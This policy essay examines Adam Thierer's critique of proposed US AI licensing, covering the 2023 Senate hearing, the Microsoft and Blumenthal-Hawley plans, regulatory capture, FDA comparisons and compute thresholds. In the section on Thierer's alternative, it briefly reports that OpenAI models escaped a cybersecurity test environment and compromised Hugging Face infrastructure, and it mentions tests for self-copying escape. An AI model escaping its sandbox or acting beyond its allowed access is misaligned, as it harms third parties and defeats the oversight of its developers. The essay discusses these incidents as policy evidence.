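# Adam Thierer's "Computational Control Commission" critique of AI licensing

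## The 2023 proposals to license AI and Thierer's name for them

In 2023, several American senators and technology executives proposed a federal agency to license powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. "Computational Control Commission" is a mocking name for such an agency, and is taken to be the coinage of Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute in Washington. TIME described the think tank as center-right and pro-free market in an article that R Street excerpted as *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. Thierer came to R Street after 12 years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, and his biography in *Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2025) says his work centers on "permissionless innovation."

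Permissionless innovation lets anyone build and sell a new technology by default, unless somebody can point to a specific harm that justifies a rule. Under the precautionary principle, a new technology stays restricted until its maker shows that it is safe. A company with a new chatbot would therefore have to persuade an official before releasing it, whereas permissionless innovation would let the company release it and answer afterwards, in court or to a consumer protection agency, for any damage.

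Thierer's position allows for legal regulation. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), he and Neil Chilson, a lawyer and technology-policy analyst, pointed out that agencies such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can already take unsafe products off the market, whether or not they contain AI. They also wanted regulators to consider soft law first, meaning standards, codes and norms that guide conduct without legal force.

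A licensing regime is the plainest legal form of the precautionary principle. It forbids an activity, here training or releasing an AI model, until a government body permits it. In the United States, nuclear power plants need a license, and new drugs need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. Registration is a milder duty that requires a company to tell a government body about its model and the tests it has run, but not to wait for an answer unless the law says so. People who write about AI policy often blur the two, although only licensing gives the government the power to refuse.

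Regulatory capture occurs when an agency serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. It matters more than usual in this debate because some of the firms that would need licenses were asking for the requirement.

### The Senate hearing of May 16, 2023

Less than six months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee called three witnesses to testify about rules for AI: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University.

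Altman himself suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" in his opening statement, for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He gave more detail when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman's first was a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," with the power to revoke a license later. He then asked for safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape into the wild, and for audits by independent experts.

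"Scale of capabilities" is imprecise, and Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman exactly what a law should cover. Altman answered that the easiest line to draw, though he was not sure it was the best, would be based on compute, the computing power that goes into a model: "Above this amount of compute, you are in this regime." He said the threshold would have to change over time and might come down as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman offered a model that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

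He set two further limits. He said less capable models, including those from start-ups, individual researchers and the open-source community, should be able to proceed under a different framework. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licensing scheme for the approach to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and not for what models could do in 2023.

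Senator Lindsey Graham noted that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licenses too. Altman said yes. Senator Peter Welch made the same comparison near the end of the hearing, and Altman called it "a great analogy." Marcus leaned towards a model like the FDA's, in which a developer would have to make a safety case to get a license, explaining to qualified outside reviewers why the benefits outweigh the harms. He also listed regulatory capture among the dangers of a new agency.

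Montgomery partly dissented. IBM wanted what she called "precision regulation," which would set rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. She told Graham she did not think the country needed an agency to regulate the technology itself, then conceded that some tools might need a license. Later, when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized agency alongside existing ones, she said "absolutely." The industry was less united behind a licensing agency than the exchange between Graham and Altman suggests, but no witness ruled one out.

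Thierer published his answer the same day. His running list of his AI writings gives its title as "Here Come the Code Cops," followed by a warning that the hearing had opened the way to an "FDA for Algorithms" and to "AI Occupational Licensing." In the title, he compares AI licensing to the approval of drugs before sale and to the permits that American states require of people in certain trades, from medicine to hairdressing.

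### Microsoft's blueprint and the June essays

On May 25, nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. One of its five points concerned AI systems that run critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. Microsoft wanted the government to define a class of high-risk systems, and suggested starting with those that affect large networks, direct physical equipment, act with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm. A utility's customer service chatbot would fall outside the class. High-risk systems would need "safety brakes," a way to shut them down if they behaved in unintended ways, and could run only on licensed AI infrastructure.

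Whoever operates the computers would hold that license. Microsoft said this need not be a giant cloud company like itself, since a power company could build its own facility and qualify. To get the license, an operator would have to provide a second, separate layer of human control in case the first one failed. Microsoft did not name the office that would issue the license in this part of the plan. Fortune (2023) reported that the company's president, Brad Smith, wanted a new federal agency for advanced models more generally, with rules for companies using those models that resembled banks' safeguards against fraud.

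Altman's license would have applied to a model, but this one would have applied to the machines that run it. That brought the proposals closer to Thierer's larger worry, government control of computing itself. His May 29 reply is titled "Microsoft's New AI Regulatory Framework & the Coming Battle over Computational Control."

Thierer's essay with Chilson followed on June 5. They used "FDA for algorithms" to mean a regime in which new AI applications need approval before they reach the market. They noted that no American agency had ever overseen computers, software or other general-purpose technologies as a class, and that the country had relied instead on the courts, consumer protection law, rules for particular applications and competition. In their view, an agency with authority over every use of AI would become "a shadow legislator that would replace Congress." Their case rested on the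 objections that no single body of expertise would justify such an agency and that the leading AI companies would probably capture it.

Chilson and Thierer were right that the senators at the hearing welcomed the witnesses' requests for regulation, but they left out how much the same senators doubted that an agency would work. They wrote that Senator Dick Durbin took "great joy" in hearing AI firms say "Stop me before I innovate again!" and that, for him, only the question of how to achieve this now mattered. The U.S. Senate record shows that the phrase was Durbin's own paraphrase of the witnesses, and that he went on to say he was "just curious" how Congress would do it. Soon afterwards he doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, was warier still and warned that the companies would outmaneuver any new agency that lacked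 money and scientific expertise.

Also in June, R Street published Thierer's Policy Study No. 291, "Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics." In a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, Thierer explained that he had finished the study a few months earlier, before Altman and Microsoft made their May 2023 proposals, and referred readers to the May 29 essay as the follow-up. The study starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis," roughly the idea that some future invention could devastate civilization unless governments gain extraordinary powers to prevent it. It argues that a worldwide AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work.

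### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In September, Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, developed the spring's discussions into an outline for legislation, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. Its first part was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The other four covered legal liability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

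The regime would cover developers of "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and developers of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, according to the senators' proposal as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). Both categories went beyond what Altman had asked for in May. GPT-4 was already on the market, and he had said that licensing was not for the abilities of existing models. Facial recognition software need not be especially capable; it was included because of how people use it, an approach closer to IBM's.

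Despite the heading, the senators may not have wanted a license in the strict sense. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), described the requirement as a duty to "register" with the oversight body. Another firm, Crowell, noted that the body could audit "companies seeking licenses," and a company seeking a license could presumably be refused one. The second reading fits the heading better, but the framework was an outline and could leave open a question that a statute would have to settle.

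The Center for AI Policy praised the plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* but asked that the eventual bill give specific criteria for which systems need a license, with thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as it learned more. Smith (2023), testifying for Microsoft on September 12, also welcomed the framework, especially because it assigned different responsibilities to the companies that develop AI and the companies that deploy it.

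On September 13, Thierer published an essay titled "Blumenthal-Hawley AI Regulatory Framework Escalates the War on Computation." That same week he spoke on a panel about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In his Technology Liberation Front (2023) post about the event, he wrote that some policymakers were about to trade a hypothetical existential risk from powerful AI for a "very real" one, "authoritarian govt control over computation/science."

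Thierer's opposition to licensing outlasted the companies' enthusiasm for it. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that by May 2025 Altman and Smith were both urging senators to take a hands-off approach to AI.

### The label

No first use of the exact phrase "Computational Control Commission" has been found, and it appears in none of the titles on Thierer's list of his work, which he last updated in April 2025. He used "Computational Control" in the titles of the May 29 essay on Microsoft and another essay from February 2024. He had used "commission" as a pejorative since at least 2014, when he criticized the idea of a "Federal Robotics Commission." In July 2023 he published "The FTC Looks to Become the Federal AI Commission," about the Federal Trade Commission. Thierer or someone else may have combined the two terms to make the three-word label.

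The name is still a fair guide to his argument because it emphasizes computation. The senators and executives spoke of licensing models, or certain uses of them. Thierer objected that such a license would end as state control over computing in general. He was still making this argument in September 2026, when he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a new bill in *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* for envisioning "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation."

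## A single licensing agency: expertise, capture and the cost to innovation

Chilson and Thierer objected that a new AI agency would lack distinct expertise and invite capture. In their June 2023 essay on the R Street Institute's website, they also argued that formal approval would slow a technology that developers update weekly or even daily. They made this point about compulsory audits and impact assessments, but it applies even more strongly to licensing, since a developer who needs a license cannot release a model before getting it.

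### Expertise

Chilson and Thierer reason that because governments set up specialized agencies to divide labor, a new agency is worth having only if it supplies knowledge that Congress and the other agencies lack. They grant that AI has a common technical core and that the government might benefit from gathering the people who understand it in one place. But they argue that deciding whether a particular use of AI is acceptable takes other knowledge. The risks in transport or policing are unlike those in music or gaming, and the people who understand transport risks already work at transport agencies. They therefore fear that a single AI agency would become a "shadow legislator" making policy for the whole economy.

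This is a good argument against an agency with authority over every use of AI, but Altman had asked for one that licensed only the most capable models. It works better against the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which also covered facial recognition, because whether the police should use that technology is a question about policing and civil rights. Frontier models raise much more technical questions, such as whether they can copy themselves to other computers or help a novice make a pathogen, and Congress did not create its highway and drug agencies to answer them.

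Much therefore depends on whether the danger lies in the model or in its uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call this the central debate in frontier AI policy and propose avoiding it with rules that cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Dean Ball has co-written an essay with Thierer, so a person can oppose broad AI rules without having to favor regulating uses alone.

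Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, defended regulators at the Brookings event where Thierer spoke in September 2023. In the transcript, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Brookings, 2023), he says that his facial recognition bill took more than two years of work and that Congress could never legislate for every harmful application one at a time. He argues that regulators work on a subject every day and can correct their own mistakes without a new act of Congress.

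Lieu's reply explains why Congress might want to delegate, but not why it should delegate to a single agency. He said he had no preference between one body like the FDA and more power for, say, eight existing ones, and he wanted an expert commission to study the choice. His point about correction is also weaker now. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that in June 2024 the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A new AI agency could still revise its rules, but the revisions would be legally secure only where Congress had expressly given it the power to make them.

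Gillian Hadfield, who directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, challenged Thierer more directly on the panel that followed. She agreed that existing agencies and tort law already cover a good deal, but thought they were poorly equipped for AI systems that act on their own. She also worried that academics could no longer reproduce or test the largest models in their own labs. She proposed starting with registration. A developer would have to tell a national agency about a frontier model's size, training data, capabilities and tests before anyone could buy or sell the model's services. The agency could later add conditions, such as a ban on supplying certain users. Hadfield expected registration to grow into licensing in this way, but she did not want to start with licensing.

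Thierer conceded more than his essays might suggest. According to the Brookings transcript, he was "all right with certain types of registration" and would not argue against transparency in general, though he raised trade secrets and security as difficulties. But he rejected the idea that the government could not see what was coming, saying he could think of no technology that people had studied more thoroughly before it spread. That may be true of AI as a subject, but an official could not learn from such study what one company's unreleased model can do, which was Hadfield's concern.

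### Capture

Chilson and Thierer believe all agencies tend toward capture. In the R Street Institute essay, they say the risk is highest for agencies that write rules for a single industry, because the agency and the industry both prefer to avoid disruption. Companies that help write the first rules can also favor requirements they can afford to meet but their rivals cannot. In a study from that March, R Street called the general pattern the "innovation cage," in which opponents of change lock in old rules that benefit incumbent companies and other special interests (R Street Institute, 2023).

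The capture objection is in tension with the one about expertise. An agency responsible for every use of AI would deal with carmakers, hospitals and banks as well as AI companies, so it would be hard for any single industry to control. An agency that licensed only frontier models would deal with a handful of companies and be much easier to capture, but it would also have specialized expertise. The two objections are strongest as a dilemma between a broad agency that lacks expertise and a narrow one that is easily captured, but Chilson and Thierer do not present them that way. Their alternative relies on bodies such as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which by their account should be especially prone to capture, though by carmakers rather than AI companies.

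To illustrate the arithmetic behind the claim about rivals' costs, suppose a license costs every applicant $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. The table shows that cost as a share of the project's budget, first with no exemption and then with one for projects under $100 million.

| Project budget | Share with no exemption | Share with an exemption below $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
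| $90 million | 11% | 0% |
| $110 million | 9% | 9% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |

With no exemption, the small developer's burden, relative to its budget, is 50 times heavier than the large developer's. Exempting small projects removes the small developer's burden, and Altman had asked for lighter treatment of less capable models. But the burden then falls most heavily on medium-sized companies, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders. A developer that expands a project from $90 million to $110 million must pay $30 million for $20 million of extra work, so it has a reason to stay small.

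An exemption also lets the leading companies keep their influence over the agency. They could still help design the tests, press for a lower threshold after passing, or hire the officials who run the tests. Thierer (2025) was still making this argument in September 2025, when he quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful" in testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee.

Officials could also abuse licensing for political ends. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* doubts that GIPPR, a chatbot from the conservative search engine TUSK, would get a license. An exemption for small developers would probably protect GIPPR, but not a larger company that had angered the government.

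The FDA gives some idea of what capture looks like. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from the companies under review pay for 65 percent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports on how it spends them. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. An AI agency might have a further conflict of interest, because it would probably need to rent computers for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, all of which sell AI products that it would oversee.

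From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had more than three million licenses to manage. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he writes that licenses to use the airwaves came to protect the companies that held them more than the public. He agrees with Thierer that licensing AI would enrich incumbents, but still wants a new federal agency to enforce standards on all AI providers, large and small, for the effects of their products. As an example of such standards, he cites the FCC limits on radio interference that Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet.

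Wheeler's position shows that the capture argument is stronger against licenses than against agencies. But his plan would also burden small companies, because standards that apply to everyone would bring back some of the fixed costs that an exemption removes. The size of that burden would depend on how cheaply a developer could show that it complied.

Congress can also design an agency to resist capture. It created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1975 because the previous body had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, as Just Security recounts. Congress could similarly create an AI agency with no duty to promote AI, although that would not stop staff from moving between the agency and the industry it regulates.

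Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the Brookings panel that AI companies might also welcome rules because each would like to spend more time on safety but fears that a less careful rival would get ahead. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then changed its structure to raise money. Some unhappy employees left to found Anthropic with a stronger focus on safety, but in Hendrycks's view competition pushed it to behave in much the same way as OpenAI. He said the companies had no shared standards and no "referee."

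If Hendrycks is right, a company that asks for regulation may want relief from a race rather than protection from its rivals. Either motive would produce the same request, and Altman's later turn against strict rules does not show which one he had in 2023. Hendrycks's argument supports binding rules for all the leading companies, but those rules could be a testing standard with heavy fines. Supporters of licensing also have to show that fines would come too late.

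### Innovation and the nuclear example

Thierer was arguing for trial and error before the licensing debate began. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he describes how companies learn from mistakes, improve their designs and lower their costs, and he cites J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?* for the claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power and other fields. Prior approval interrupts this process because a company cannot learn from customers until it is allowed to serve them.

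He puts the nuclear example more bluntly in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, saying that the country has "precautionary-principled" nuclear power out of existence. Good evidence supports part of this claim. According to Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Deregulation* (2025), NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor to get the NRC to certify one design, and it still needed a license after that.

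"Out of existence" is an exaggeration, since the NRC oversees 94 commercial reactors, according to Fierce Network. NuScale's costs show how expensive the review was, but not how many reactors the country would have built with a cheaper one. High interest rates, construction overruns and cheap natural gas have also held back nuclear power. The example supports the narrower claim that a licensing agency can make each new design very expensive and so discourage companies from trying many of them.

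The history of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also bears on Lieu's hope that regulators will correct themselves. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reports that the federal government recently directed the NRC to overhaul its licensing rules to make them faster and more consistent. So a licensing regime can change, but in this case the push came from outside the agency and half a century after Congress created it, and AI developers probably wouldn't wait that long.

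Brookings commentary on AI and market incentives disputes the assumption that regulation affects the amount of innovation more than market forces do. Markets can also push a technology in a harmful direction when companies do not pay for the damage they cause. On this view, a rule that slows some releases may still improve what companies build. A fair comparison would still have to weigh the accidents prevented against the delay of useful products.

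Thierer accepts precaution in some cases. In the R Street Institute interview he says the grounds for it are stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic." If all five conditions must hold, hardly any of the dangers that worry Hendrycks would qualify, since nobody can show that an AI-assisted pandemic is highly probable or immediate. Better estimates of how much licensing would hold back innovation would not resolve this disagreement, because supporters of licensing weigh probability against severity and think a small chance of an enormous disaster can justify a delay.

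### How far the FDA comparison goes

Thierer and Chilson used "FDA for algorithms" as a warning, while Marcus had offered the FDA as a model. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the agency, finds the fit poor if Congress simply copied it. Carpenter (2024) examines what he calls approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants or refuses a license at least partly on the results. He identifies four difficulties:

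- Officials would struggle to define the product. It might be a model, an update to it or an application built on it.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms.
- The risks may spread from one place to another, whereas most drugs endanger only the person who takes them.
- Many different companies share the work of building an AI system and putting it to use.

Carpenter does not rule out approval. He thinks better tests, and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these problems.

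The AI Now Institute notes that before a drug trial, the FDA and the manufacturer agree on an "end point," a measurable result such as a smaller tumor, that will show whether the drug works. A general-purpose model has no single purpose and therefore no obvious end point. The institute concludes that FDA-style review suits particular applications best and may be unworkable for the models underneath them. That conclusion supports Chilson and Thierer's preference for regulating uses.

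The same study credits the FDA with a benefit they leave out. Drug companies must produce evidence about a product before selling it, so the approval process has taught doctors and the public a great deal about how drugs work. The agency's refusal to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in countries that had allowed it, also helped persuade Americans that the agency needed strong powers. The institute takes no position on whether the United States should have a new AI agency, but it thinks a regulator has the most power over a company before release.

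Even advocates of prior approval do not think the government is ready for it. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of approval for frontier AI, but lists several steps that should come first. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Prior approval has evidently not kept AI out of medicine, although the number does not measure how many devices companies abandoned or delayed.

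### Thierer's alternative

Winter and Bullock oversimplify Thierer's position when they use him, in *Radical Optionality*, as their example of a writer who would leave AI to the market. At Brookings he joked that he had become "an apologist for the administrative state," because he wanted the government to use the agencies it already had. He said the FDA was regulating medical AI "very aggressively" and counted this in favor of existing law, even though the FDA often requires approval before sale. He also said that companies' voluntary promises to the White House were not really voluntary, since the companies made them under the threat of something worse.

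In March 2024, Thierer (2024) told a House Oversight subcommittee that regulators should judge what AI systems do, not how developers build them. He added civil rights law to the recalls and consumer law he had discussed in the 2023 essay, and he expected the courts to deal with unforeseen harms. He also noted that America had no "Federal Computer Commission," a phrase very close to the label people now attach to him.

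In June, Thierer (2024) asked the Joint Economic Committee for a "learning period" during which Congress would block new general AI agencies, licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms. Federal departments would meanwhile list the powers they already had over AI, so Congress could fill any gaps with narrow laws.

This system works reasonably well once a product has injured someone or misled a customer. A car with faulty driving software, for example, has a manufacturer, a regulator and a recall procedure. But the AI Now Institute warns that enforcement often begins only after a journalist or whistleblower has exposed the harm, and that large companies can treat fines as a cost of business. It also finds that the FDA has much less power over a drug after it goes on sale.

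These laws are much harder to apply to an unreleased general-purpose model. There is nothing to recall, no customer has bought anything, and a lawsuit usually requires an injured party. Soft law could persuade the developer to run safety tests, but could not make it act on the results. If the developer then releases the model with open weights, anyone can download and run it, and a recall will not retrieve the copies.

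A model can also do damage before its release. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Hugging Face could presumably sue, so Thierer's alternative would offer a remedy afterwards, but product recalls, consumer law and a license that applied only to release would not have prevented the escape. Preventing it would have required government rules for how companies train and test their models.

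Regulators can sometimes apply existing law directly to a general model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. But the department acted after the models were already on sale, and Congress had not written those controls as a safety review for AI.

Thierer partly filled this gap in September 2025, when he proposed in testimony that the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its new Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the safety and security of frontier models. He said Congress could give them more authority and money, and could consider "light-touch" federal rules on transparency or liability. In 2023 he and Chilson had been wary of transparency mandates and had seen little reason to gather AI policy expertise in one place. But by 2025 he argued that state officials lacked the technical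 knowledge and classified intelligence available to federal officials.

He still opposed licensing. In the same testimony he warned against a hypothetical "California Computer Commission" with power to license every aspect of computing, and he wanted most regulation to address harmful uses after the fact. But he had accepted that frontier models need specialist federal oversight. He did not specify whether the extra authority should allow the center to demand access to unreleased models or delay those that failed its tests.

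## Compute thresholds: enforcement, surveillance and foreign rivals

Congress would have to define frontier models before it could license them or even require reports on them. Altman told the Senate that the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of compute, and several governments have since set one. Thierer objects that no government could enforce such a threshold without monitoring computers in general, and that China would ignore it anyway.

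### How a threshold works

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct that parameter. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations (FLOP), which is just above a threshold of 10^26.

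If researchers then find a method that needs only a third as much compute for the same result, an equally capable model will take 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The law would not cover its developer, even though the model is just as dangerous. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to exceed a fixed threshold, including companies far behind the frontier.

### What the existing thresholds require

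President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, six weeks after the Brookings panel, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in 2025. All three set training-compute thresholds that determine who must report, test or publish, but none requires developers to get a license first.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | License needed before release? |
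|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning | Publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | No |

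The European law comes closest to licensing. The Commission cannot hold up a model's release, but it can order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model afterwards. OpenAI has already used the law's reporting system to tell the European AI Office about the escape of its models into Hugging Face's systems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Biden based his reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A president probably could not go much further alone. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the act among the most promising existing powers, but concludes that robust oversight of frontier models would "almost certainly require new legislation."

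Some of the scholars who wanted thresholds did see them as a step towards licensing. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including Hadfield and Anton Korinek, the economist who moderated the Brookings panel, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building. To make companies comply, it considered both an enforcement agency and a license to train or release frontier models. It suggested training compute above, for example, 10^26 FLOP as a simple way to identify such models. Thierer said on the panel that he had not seen "a concrete metric" that made sense. He may have thought this one a poor choice, but it was concrete, and the Biden order soon adopted the same number.

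Hadfield developed her registration scheme with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. In the Brookings transcript, she calls it the "seed crystal" for a future agency and compares it to the rule that a corporation must register before doing business in a state. Data centers might also have to register and disclose any customer's compute use above a certain level. The government could then cut off a criminal group's access to chips instead of merely forbidding it to build a model.

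Her scheme is stricter than the word "registration" suggests, because a developer who broke the agency's conditions could lose its registration and with it the right to sell the model's services. Registration would still differ from a license if the agency had to accept every complete form, but the difference would be mostly in name if the agency could reject a form because it disliked the test results. Thierer accepts "certain types of registration", but it is unclear whether he would accept hers.

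### Whether compute measures the right thing

Ball and Ramakrishnan trace the problem with thresholds to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. About two weeks later, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10^26 threshold. Most people had expected the next advance to come from a much larger training run, but o1 improved with the computing power it used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

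They also show how hard it is to say what "training compute" includes. A developer might use one model to write practice problems for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether the first model's work counts towards the second model's total. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so some of the work happens twice. If a model above the threshold designs a more efficient model below it, the law might or might not cover the second one. Different states could answer these questions differently. Companies would have a reason to choose answers that kept them under the threshold, and regulators would then have a reason to audit them. Thierer could fairly cite this in support of his critique, because enforcing a rule that looks like simple arithmetic may require inspectors.

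Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. Spending is easier to audit than FLOP, and small companies could stop worrying about the law. Such a law could also cover dangers that have little to do with any one model's size, such as poor protection of algorithmic secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

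Some staff at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) still preferred compute thresholds. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written to advise a California working group on frontier models, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) grant that any number is somewhat arbitrary, but so is a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66. They also argue that training compute remains relevant after o1, because when two models run for the same amount of time on a problem, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Disputes over what counts as training compute should matter less when most models are ten times above or below the threshold.

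They recommend compute only as an "initial filter," followed by capability tests. This would answer one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's own worries, that a law triggered by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. If crossing the compute threshold itself created a duty to test, a developer could not avoid the law by staying ignorant.

The filter works only if somebody keeps it up to date. Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, and note that the final version of SB 1047 allowed almost no adjustment except for inflation. They suggest regular reviews and a clause limiting any update to the most advanced models, so that an agency could not gradually extend its power to ordinary chatbots. SB 53 goes part of the way by requiring a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, but it leaves the decision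 to the legislature.

The two camps are closer than they seem. SB 53 already combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. A spending threshold would miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small company, which is also the case that a compute threshold handles worst.

### Code, chips and surveillance

Thierer (2023) makes his fullest case against controlling compute in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He writes that officials can track drones because they are physical objects, but digital code is information, and its "quicksilver nature" makes it hard to contain. He quotes the Brookings scholar John Villasenor on how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses, while data and computing power are easy to get and have an "essentially limitless list" of lawful uses.

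Thierer thinks enforcing compute thresholds would lead to surveillance. The same chips can train a medical model or a weapon, so an official who wanted to stop only the weapon would have to watch researchers in real time and judge every possible use of their work. Thierer was mainly answering Bostrom, who had considered worldwide surveillance as a way to prevent catastrophe. Thierer doubts that it would catch everyone, expects it to scare scientists away from useful research, and quotes another analyst's warning that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk."

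On the Brookings panel, Thierer applied the argument to frontier regulation, which he said threatened to become "an all-out war on computation and computing." His examples included licensing, controls on the movement of chips, bans on open-source technology, surveillance of scientists and talk of bombing data centers. These were all real proposals, but different people made them, and someone can accept one without accepting the rest. A company can report a training run without letting the government watch its scientists. Licensing would need more enforcement than reporting, because someone has to catch the developers who never apply. In the TIME article that the R Street Institute excerpted, Thierer said this would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance.

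A compute threshold is harder to enforce if developers can easily hide. Thierer suggests that the cost of materials may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but would not constrain algorithms, which have no physical form. Cost does little to prevent someone from copying a finished model, but it does limit who can train one at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and count only five to ten American companies that make them.

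Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in training. Running at 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 of them would need roughly 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The chips alone would cost about $400 million, at the price of around $40,000 each given in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. It would be hard to buy, house and power them for most of a year without anyone noticing. Lieu told the Brookings audience that the power such companies use "can be seen from space," so he doubted that the government would learn much from registration.

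Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, likewise argues in *Keep the Future Human* that compute is far easier to control than software's abilities. Some opponents of licensing agree. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, published in From the New World, prefers limits on total FLOP to a licensing agency, because a numerical limit applies equally to every company while an agency can favor established companies.

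Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends a much stricter scheme called Plan A, which would let the United States and China verify a deal to limit AI. Chip factories, their customers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and anyone reselling chips would need permission. Alexander compares this to American rules for drugs such as Xanax and Adderall, which burden factories, pharmacies, doctors and patients but have not produced a police state. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and bigger companies own them.

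He also responds to the fear that officials would search people's homes. The largest successful training run on scattered chips reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and even that run used specialized AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world.

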